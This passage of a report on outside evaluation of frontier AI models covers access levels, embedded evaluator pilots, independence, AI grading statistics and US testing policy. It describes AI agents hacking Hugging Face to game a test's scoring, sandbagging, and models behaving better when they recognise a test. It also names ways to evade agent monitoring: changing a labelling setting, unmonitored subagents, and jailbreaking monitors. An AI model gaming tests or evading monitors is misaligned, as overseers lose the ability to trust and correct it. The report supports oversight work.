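| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

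With level 1 access, testers can find obvious dangers and weak safeguards. A version without safeguards helps them tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it. But they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. The security risk is lowest at this level because the model's internals stay hidden, although the version without safeguards could help anyone who stole the evaluator's login.

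Level 2 gives testers better ways to look for hidden abilities. One is fine-tuning, which undid the sandbagging in AISI's auditing game. Another is seeing the model's probabilities, which requires far less sampling. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting its reply with a particular forbidden word, a tester would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but could read the probability from a single query. Seeing probabilities helps less with long agent tasks, which a model can complete in many ways.

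The same probabilities can reveal trade secrets, because an evaluator can use them to work out parts of the model's design, such as its size. Notes on how testers got past the safeguards would be useful to an attacker.

Level 3 lets testers run probes on a model's internal activity and use attacks that alter this activity directly. These attacks can uncover abilities that no prompt would. Level 3 also carries the greatest risk of theft, since someone with this access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

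They consider level 2 clearly feasible for developers. Companies have offered most of its parts at one time or another, including fine-tuning and word probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the British and American government institutes details of their filters. But these examples do not show that any evaluator has had every part of level 2 at once.

More of one kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who gets an extra month but can't fine-tune the model may still miss that it is sandbagging. An evaluator who gets 1,000 pages of internal records but has only five days to test can hardly use them.

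### What evaluators get in practice

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding tool and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR therefore had level 1 access to the model. Some red-teamers of the same model had level 2 access because they also saw how its filters labelled each message.

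Developers sometimes say very little about their own tests. In 2025, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This would have warned METR of a large disagreement, but it did not let METR check whether OpenAI's tests were any good.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared a wide range of non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. This let an outside evaluator compare the companies' internal practices, which isn't possible by testing publicly released models.

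Usage caps on testers' shared connections can undo much of the benefit of good access. If a developer allowed two million tokens a minute, AISI's full hacking test, which can use almost 27 billion, would take more than nine days of continuous running. If three groups shared that connection equally, the test would take four weeks.

### Contracts and independence

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

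A developer's right to block reports matters even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of 100 evaluations and developers block half of those reports. The public would see serious problems in 10 of the 90 published reports (11%) and would underestimate how common they are. If every evaluation had to be announced in advance, readers could at least see that reports were missing.

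The contracts can also be less restrictive. METR could publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without the four companies' approval, even though it had seen their confidential information.

Developers can influence evaluators even without a contract, because they can decline to invite them back. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Even a government institute with a long record of testing a company's models can be refused. The pressure to stay on good terms with developers could lead evaluators to soften their wording or avoid certain questions, which would be hard to detect in a report.

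METR does not take payment from the companies for these assessments, which removes one source of pressure. It still depends on them for access to the models and often for computing power.

### METR's pilot at Anthropic

Embedded assessments give evaluators access similar to that of the developer's own risk staff, usually at the developer's offices. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already have on-site inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it. OpenAI reports that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype that it never intended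 to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, identify METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses:

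- The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. An agent could avoid it by changing a single setting.
- A bug left "subagents", the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work, entirely unmonitored. Anthropic fixed this within 24 hours of METR's finding it.
- Simple jailbreaks reliably fooled the AI monitors, even when METR warned the monitors about the attack.

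METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with level 3 access to the model could have missed it, because the flaw was in the software around the model. This is the best evidence so far that embedded access can reveal things that ordinary tests can't.

METR's published account of the pilot does not mention testing whether a monitoring alert would reach the right person in time. Such testing matters because an alert can go unheeded, as one later did before the Hugging Face breach.

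### Six days at OpenAI

After the breach, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the agents' behaviour from OpenAI's offices. They describe the work in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. They also did not cover the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May.

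The investigators could not query the withdrawn prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could read what the agents wrote, but could not rerun the model with clearer instructions or a solvable task to see whether it would behave differently. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data and had to ask for each dataset.

Being on site helped Wijk and colleagues get better data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They would learn little from such a sample about agents that had stayed out of the attack. The planned two days grew to six over three visits, and on the last visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete these were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote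 it. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

The evidence included 1.2 million message-board entries and many transcripts, each millions of tokens long. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limits at their request, and they used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they could not rule out deception.

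OpenAI could redact any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* except the agreed description of its scope and terms. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. One reader argued in a comment that nobody could call such a report independent, because OpenAI could cut text, refuse future access or stop providing free tokens.

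OpenAI chose most of the report's boundaries, but the report still contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, and it describes its own limits. It provides good evidence about how the agents behaved during one week in July, but almost none about whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate.

### What developers had delivered by December 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise of employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

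Anthropic began to carry out its promise within weeks. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

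OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including Apollo Research. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's part. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

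Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise because the evaluators do not get employee-level access. Apollo's own description, which refers to "scoped rules of access", supports this. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, does not mention Altman's promise.

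The table shows how far the work had got by early December.

| Developer | Evaluators | Subject | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One person from METR | Monitoring of internal agents | Three weeks | Published in March |
| OpenAI | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Agents' behaviour in the breach | Six days | Published in August |
| OpenAI | One from METR, one from Redwood Research | Monitoring of internal agents | Three weeks | Published in October |
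| Anthropic | Six from METR | Risk assessment | Ongoing | Began by October 15 |
| OpenAI | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo | For Apollo, attempts by models to subvert controls | Four months for Apollo | Agreements signed in November |

METR reports that the two evaluators in the October study again found new weaknesses in the monitoring. The three finished projects took about 60 person-days in total, counting only working days. Apollo's pilot alone should involve about eight times as much work, but it is not due to end until about mid-March 2027. By December, embedded assessment had therefore produced useful findings only from short visits, and nobody could yet say whether a lasting presence would work better.

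Access alone doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### How long evaluators stay, and what they can publish

A fixed-length visit is easy to plan, but it can end just as evaluators begin to understand the systems. The OpenAI investigation would have been much weaker if it had stopped after the planned two days. Developers also change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, as at American nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two inspectors.

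Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may start to adopt the company's views. Rotating them would reduce this risk, but few people are qualified, and each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems. An easier check is to have colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

When evaluators can't be present continuously, someone has to decide when they visit. If the developer decides each time, it can invite them when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare. The two sides can agree that certain events, such as a large jump in capability, will trigger a visit, but often only the developer will know when one has occurred. Surprise inspections, which are common in food and drug manufacturing, would show more of the developer's normal practice, but they are hard to combine with vetting and supervised access unless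 the evaluators have clearance beforehand.

Public reporting could range from nothing to a detailed account of the evidence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

Anthropic's current arrangement with METR comes fairly close to this. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, though it can require some redactions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That explanation would be valuable even if OpenAI removed some findings, because readers would know what Apollo had been unable to examine.

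An outside evaluator can also check a company's redactions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the company's decisions about what to remove from the published version. This means the public doesn't have to rely only on Anthropic's word, though it still has to trust METR.

Publication may be too slow for an urgent problem, and a company may ignore a private warning. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug quickly, but METR's account of the pilot describes no formal procedure for cases where a company refuses to act. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators report first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. If that also fails, they could go to a government agency. Developers may resist this last step as long as they take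 part voluntarily.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around trying to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A company might claim, for example, that its monitoring covers all internal agents. The March pilot would have disproved such a claim at Anthropic. Testing specific claims produces results that are easier to interpret than a general impression of a company's safety, but evaluators also need freedom to look for problems that the company's claims don't cover.

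### Developers' concerns and possible remedies

Embedded evaluators may learn trade secrets by overhearing conversations or seeing valuable research unrelated to their work. Developers can limit what evaluators see, supervise them, provide company computers and stop them from taking copies away. Anthropic has provided equipment and workspace, OpenAI has limited Apollo's access, and both companies have used redactions.

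An evaluator could also join a competitor later. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI evaluators, but give no example of a developer that has tried it. They point out that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. However, a long waiting period would make it harder to recruit evaluators.

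Remote access creates a security risk because someone can steal the evaluators' login details. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more serious. Working on site with company equipment reduces this risk, which is one reason a developer might prefer embedded evaluators to remote ones.

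Structured access makes it safer for evaluators to work remotely. The model stays on the developer's servers, and evaluators can use only approved tools, for example to fine-tune it or read some of its internal activity. Developers have already offered parts of this through their APIs. Structured access makes outright theft harder, but evaluators might still infer secrets from the results.

Privacy-preserving tools could keep an evaluator's private test out of a developer's training data while protecting the model from the evaluator. One such tool is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which the test could run on the model without either side seeing the other's material. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data behind it.

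These methods are not yet practical for routine use on frontier models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that the methods must become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Even a perfect proof of a test score would not have exposed the labelling flaw at Anthropic, because METR had to explore the system to find it.

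A report that documents a company's failings can be used as evidence against that company. In 2020, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask that the report be kept confidential, but they cannot guarantee that it will be. Contracts could also let a developer withdraw before publication. This would encourage companies to take part but would also let them suppress bad news.

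Developers have tried to limit their legal risk with non-disclosure agreements and reviews before publication. Some risk will remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass a company would be of little use to the public. In a voluntary system, only companies that invite scrutiny take on this risk.

Giving outside evaluators access takes staff time, because developers have to vet them, set up their accounts and answer their questions. During the OpenAI investigation, nine of the company's researchers spoke with the evaluators in some depth, at an unusually busy time. A dedicated contact person and standard contracts would reduce this work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues still list contract templates as future work, so each new agreement may take a lot of negotiation.

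The time commitment is a bigger problem for evaluators. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and an evaluator who spends months in a developer's offices has less time for pre-release tests and research. If several more developers offered employee-like access at once, evaluators might not have enough staff to accept.

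## Skilled staff, and how much of their work AI can do

If several developers offered employee-like access at once, the same few organisations would have to supply most of the evaluators. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name six that do some of this work: METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, the American research organisation RAND, AISI and CAISI. Their report, which RAND published, recommends that governments and philanthropists prioritise expanding this capacity.

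### How many people do this work

AISI has about 100 employees. It has probably grown a good deal since May 2024, when it reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers, although the two figures don't count the same kinds of staff. For METR and Apollo, the number of people on a single project gives a minimum staff size. Kinniment and ten colleagues wrote up METR's capability tests in November, and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI.

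If each of the five organisations other than AISI has between 20 and 100 people testing frontier models, the total for all six would be 200 to 600. The figures for those five are guesses, and a proper estimate would need their current headcounts and budgets. The total excludes developers' own teams and commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Irregular.

The British AI assurance industry is much larger, with 12,500 jobs according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But it includes think tanks and consultancies, and most of its work presumably has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

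METR was busy in autumn 2026. In September, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5, which it had tested before release with five tasks over 10 business days, half the time the EU's code suggests. By mid-October it had six people working at Anthropic. It published a study of OpenAI's monitoring in October and the results of its harder capability tests in November. Some people may have worked on several of these projects.

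### Scarce skills and pay

Some of the hardest people to find combine two kinds of expertise, like the team AISI needed to test OpenAI's biology safeguards. Long tasks also require specialists who can do the work themselves, so that testers know how long it takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. This works out to over $300 an hour, twice what METR once paid programmers.

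Governments find it hard to match private pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. They call these staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They don't say how large the pay gap is, which anyone planning a larger institute would need to know. AISI's success in hiring its first hundred or so employees doesn't show that it could hire several hundred more on the same terms.

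Nonprofits are competing for the same people. Early in 2026, METR said it was "investing heavily in hiring".

### Shared software

An evaluation team also needs engineers to build the infrastructure for running its tasks. This includes a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to control and record the team's use of developers' models, and enough computing power to host open-weight models itself. AISI says nearly every team attempting serious evaluations has had to develop this infrastructure from scratch.

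AISI released Inspect, its free testing software, in May 2024. Inspect runs tests with many steps, scores them and keeps detailed records. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. In June 2026 AISI added its Engineering Playbook, which explains how to build the rest of the system and links to the code where AISI has released it. The playbook covers five layers:

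- **Evaluate:** the framework for running and scoring tests
- **Isolate:** containment that matches the risk of each test
- **Connect:** the link to model providers, with records and cost controls
- **Run:** the machines, data and computing that researchers use
- **Scale:** supercomputing for the largest open-weight models

Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect. If two engineers would otherwise spend six months building similar software, each organisation that adopts Inspect saves one person-year. This helps small new groups most. People who learn Inspect in one job can also use it in the next. But a fault in shared software can distort many organisations' results at once.

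AI can help maintain these systems. In July 2026, AISI described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. This is a good use of AI because an engineer can check each reported fault, and because a configuration error gave Irregular's models access to the internet.

Models can also write much of a report. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the main drafting of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, while the researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. Evaluators could write their reports the same way, but someone would still have to check every claim against the test records.

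### Tests designed by AI

Anthropic has released two tools that automate parts of behavioural testing. In Petri, one model tests another in invented situations, and a judge model scores the conversations. Bloom generates many test scenarios for a behaviour that a researcher describes. Both mainly measure a model's tendencies rather than the limits of its abilities.

METR considers sampling a model's behaviour with tools like Petri the simpler part of finding out what the model is likely to do. The harder problem is that models typically recognise a test and can behave better during it. Generating 1,000 scenarios instead of 100 doesn't help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

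Designing a good capability evaluation is harder still, because the designer has to work out what evidence would settle a question. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

The models are improving, though. According to Newsroom America, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two results are compatible, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for a researcher to use. Another year of similar progress could change the answer. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish. Someone has to judge each design, so testers can't collect thousands of results as they can with coding problems.

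Experts also spend time reviewing weak designs. If each design takes two hours to review and only one in 50 is worth using, experts spend 100 hours on review for each useful evaluation. They might do better to design the evaluation themselves.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest kind of automation, such as benchmarks that add new questions every month and software that generates a new version of a test for each run. New versions make leaked answers less useful, but they do little about saturation unless they are harder than the old ones, so people still have to invent harder tasks.

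### Grading by AI

AI graders can save a great deal of expert time, but even a fairly accurate one can give a misleading score. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and also, by mistake, 20% of wrong ones. If a model gets 10% of the answers right, the grader will report a score of 27%:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27

If another model gets 90% right, the grader will report 83%, making that model look somewhat worse than it is, while the first looks much better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the score at which these errors cancel, which is 67% for this grader. Models usually score well below that on dangerous tasks that few of them can do, so a grader like this would tend to exaggerate the danger.

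Testers can correct the score if they know the grader's error rates:

true score = (*g* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *g* is the share of all answers that the grader passes, *t* the share of right answers it passes and *f* the share of wrong answers it passes. In the example, (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) gives the correct 10%. Experts have to grade a sample of the answers by hand to estimate *t* and *f*. By the paper's formula, a grader that is right 60% of the time needs about ten times as many expert grades as one that is right 90% of the time before the correction reliably helps.

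Testers may know only a range for each error rate. If the grader passes 30% of answers, *t* is between 85% and 95%, and *f* is between 5% and 10%, the true score is between about 24% and 31%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a statistical method for using error rates this way. It says that most existing systems treat the AI grader's results as correct or apply rough fixes without modelling its errors.

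An AI judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compared pairs of models in law, engineering, maths and biology, using two AI judges. Some uncorrected comparisons were accurate only because the errors for the two models happened to cancel out. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of expert grades sometimes exaggerated the difference between them. Using separate expert grades for each model was the most consistently reliable method.

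Every new model therefore adds to the experts' work. If they grade 300 answers per model and spend 20 minutes on each, one model takes 100 hours. Grading twenty models a year on a single test would take up one expert's full working time.

### Why a weak judge saves so little

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an AI judge can reduce the number of these expert grades needed by at most half if it is no better at grading than the model is at the task. This limit holds even with the best possible correction and unlimited AI grading.

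The correction starts with two sets of answers. The AI judge grades a very large set, and both the judge and the experts grade a small random sample. Testers then calculate:

estimated score = average AI grade on the large set + average of (expert grade − AI grade) on the sample

AI grades are cheap, so testers can collect enough of them to measure the first average very precisely. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second average, which measures the AI judge's errors, and more AI grading can't reduce that uncertainty. A refined version of the method gives the AI grades less weight when they predict the experts' grades poorly.

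With this refinement, the judge reduces the number of expert grades by a factor of at most:

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at the task, *ρ*² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two.

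The table shows how this works for a model that succeeds on 80% of its tasks, when experts working alone would have to grade 1,000 answers. It assumes unlimited AI grading.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Expert grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every answer | 80% | 1,000 |
| Grades 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones correctly | 80% | 735 |
| Rejects every wrong answer, but also a quarter of right ones | 80% | 625 |
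| Grades 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones correctly | 95% | 268 |
| Grades 98% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones correctly | 98% | 117 |

The first three judges are no better than the model, so the theorem applies to them. Even the best of them saves only 375 grades, because the saving approaches half only when the model's success rate is close to 100%. A judge that is clearly better than the model can save far more.

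The table also shows why a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge is useful. The judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time and saves them no work. In a test that a model fails 99% of the time, a judge that failed every answer would agree with the experts 99% of the time but miss every dangerous success.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the experts grade a random sample, and that testers don't know in advance which tasks the judge is unreliable on. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, though only for the correction method described above. Choosing the sample more cleverly can reduce the number of expert grades needed somewhat further, but in their experiments with top models, adding a judge to such sampling rarely cut that number by more than half.

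In practice, the savings were often smaller than the limit. On exam questions and chatbot comparisons, judges giving right-or-wrong verdicts saved more than half of the expert grades only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The judges in these experiments are now old, but newer judges don't remove the problem, because the models that most need testing have improved too.

How much expert time AI grading can save depends mainly on how hard grading is compared with doing the task. Grading is easier in many hacking exercises, where the grader only has to check whether the model found the secret marker. The difficulty is more similar for a biology protocol or a research plan, where spotting a subtle mistake can take as much knowledge as writing the plan. AI grading will therefore save the least expert time on some of the tests where experts are hardest to find.

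### When the evaluator has the same flaws

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If both have learned the same false claim about a laboratory procedure, the judge will mark the model's wrong answer as correct. Dorner and colleagues cite studies in which models rated their own answers higher than other models' answers.

A judge can also penalise a model for being right. Suppose testers use a judge's answers as the answer key for a test with two choices per question, and the judge is right 84% of the time. Two newer models get right everything the judge does, plus some questions it gets wrong. The first is right 90% of the time, so it disagrees with the judge on 6% of the questions and scores 94%. The second is right 95% of the time, so it disagrees on 11% and scores 89%. The better model scores lower because each extra right answer counts as a mistake.

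More capable AI judges are less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked eight AI judges to choose between pairs of answers, then repeated the test with the order reversed. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time. The stronger MiniMax-M2.7 did so 14.7% of the time, which is still often enough that its verdicts need checking.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the vote is right only 87% of the time in the same paper's statistical model. The paper's own juries gained little from voting. Five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, but voting was unlikely to help a judge that was right less than half the time.

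*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) got better results by combining different models as judges. Two judges were enough to reduce bias when grading sentiment and toxicity, and using more than three helped little. Varying the judges' instructions and rating scales as well as the model worked better than varying the model alone. But the judges might all lack the same specialised knowledge, and their agreement would then give false confidence.

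Shared flaws also matter when models read transcripts. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which that model had taken part. METR uses AI monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance in its evaluations. It has also tested such monitoring by giving agents a second task alongside their ordinary one and asking another model to detect it. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models, which is a problem when testing the strongest model available.

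AISI has released two free tools for reviewing transcripts. Inspect Scout searches them for specific kinds of behaviour. Transect, released in autumn 2026, helps evaluators follow what an agent did, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the record. A person still makes the final judgement, which is sensible because AI readers are known to miss cheating in long transcripts.

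Defenders of AI evaluators can reply that people don't have to trust the evaluators, because checking a random sample by hand limits how much error could go unnoticed. Suppose an AI evaluator finds no cheating in 1,000 transcripts, and people who read a random 300 of them find none either. Those people can be 95% confident that the AI missed cheating in no more than eight of the 1,000. At ten minutes per transcript, the check takes 50 hours, compared with 167 hours for reading them all. The limit holds even if the evaluator has the same flaws as the model being tested, because it depends only on the people's reading.

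This works well for measuring a success rate or a cheating rate, but it can miss a rare event. If a single transcript contains the first sign of a new dangerous ability, a random sample of 300 has only a 30% chance of including it. The AI reader has to find such cases by searching every transcript, and the sample probably won't catch one it misses.

The check also depends on the people doing it being right, and the experienced researchers in AISI's auditing game were often wrong. Ten minutes is far too short to read the record of a very long task, so people have to rely on AI to choose the passages they read, and the sample is then no longer random.

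## Government testing and legal requirements

Testers, including governments, usually need the developer's consent to access a frontier model. The European Union can compel access to models on its market, but the American and British governments, whose institutes have done much of the official testing so far, must ask developers for it. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| | Who tests | Can a developer refuse? | After a bad result |
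|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The National Security Agency (secret hacking tests) and CAISI (unclassified tests) | Yes | The government can ask for early access, but the rules on testing give it no power to block a release |
| United Kingdom | AISI | Yes | AISI tells the developer, which decides what to do |
| European Union | The developer and outside evaluators; the European Commission can also test | No, if the model is on the EU market and poses a "systemic risk" | The Commission can restrict the model or fine the developer |
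| California | The developer | It must publish a safety framework and follow it, but need not use outside testers | The state can fine a developer that breaks the law |

### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework for developers.

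The test is a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which they can work with the government to choose. These partners may get the model well before the public does. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the terms of the order.

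The designation is meant to help defenders, not to serve as a penalty. It is supposed to give operators of critical infrastructure time to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This is a sensible response to a model like GPT-6 Astra, which found zero-days during its evaluation. But the order doesn't let the government stop a release, and it explicitly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

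Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers can't opt out of the NSA's part, because the agency will assess models whether or not their makers cooperate. That is true of any model the NSA can obtain, including every public one, but it still needs the developer's help to assess an unreleased model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it builds significant institutions, which a later government could make compulsory.

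The government can also pressure developers in other ways. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that knows this may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then Protect Democracy had criticised the framework, and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it amid allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump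 admin could be using AI framework*). The government cannot easily disprove these allegations while the framework remains secret.

The largest developers seem willing to take part in government reviews. In June, OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models, and the White House was urging Meta to do the same (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

### CAISI under a new name

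CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't limit the centre to superhuman systems. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, so the centre is an important federal tester for biology. NIST's description does not mention the automation of AI research, which Anthropic and METR have both found hard to rule out.

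The centre also has a small part in the secret benchmark, although the NSA still makes the decision. The final order, unlike an earlier draft, involves the Commerce Department through NIST's director, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The centre has also assessed foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers do not need an agreement with the developer, but they can only start once the model is public.

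The centre both tests models and writes guidance. Its draft guidance on how to run uplift studies is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. Developers will not have to follow the final version, but outsiders could use it as a standard for judging the studies that developers publish.

### Washington's response to the summer's incidents

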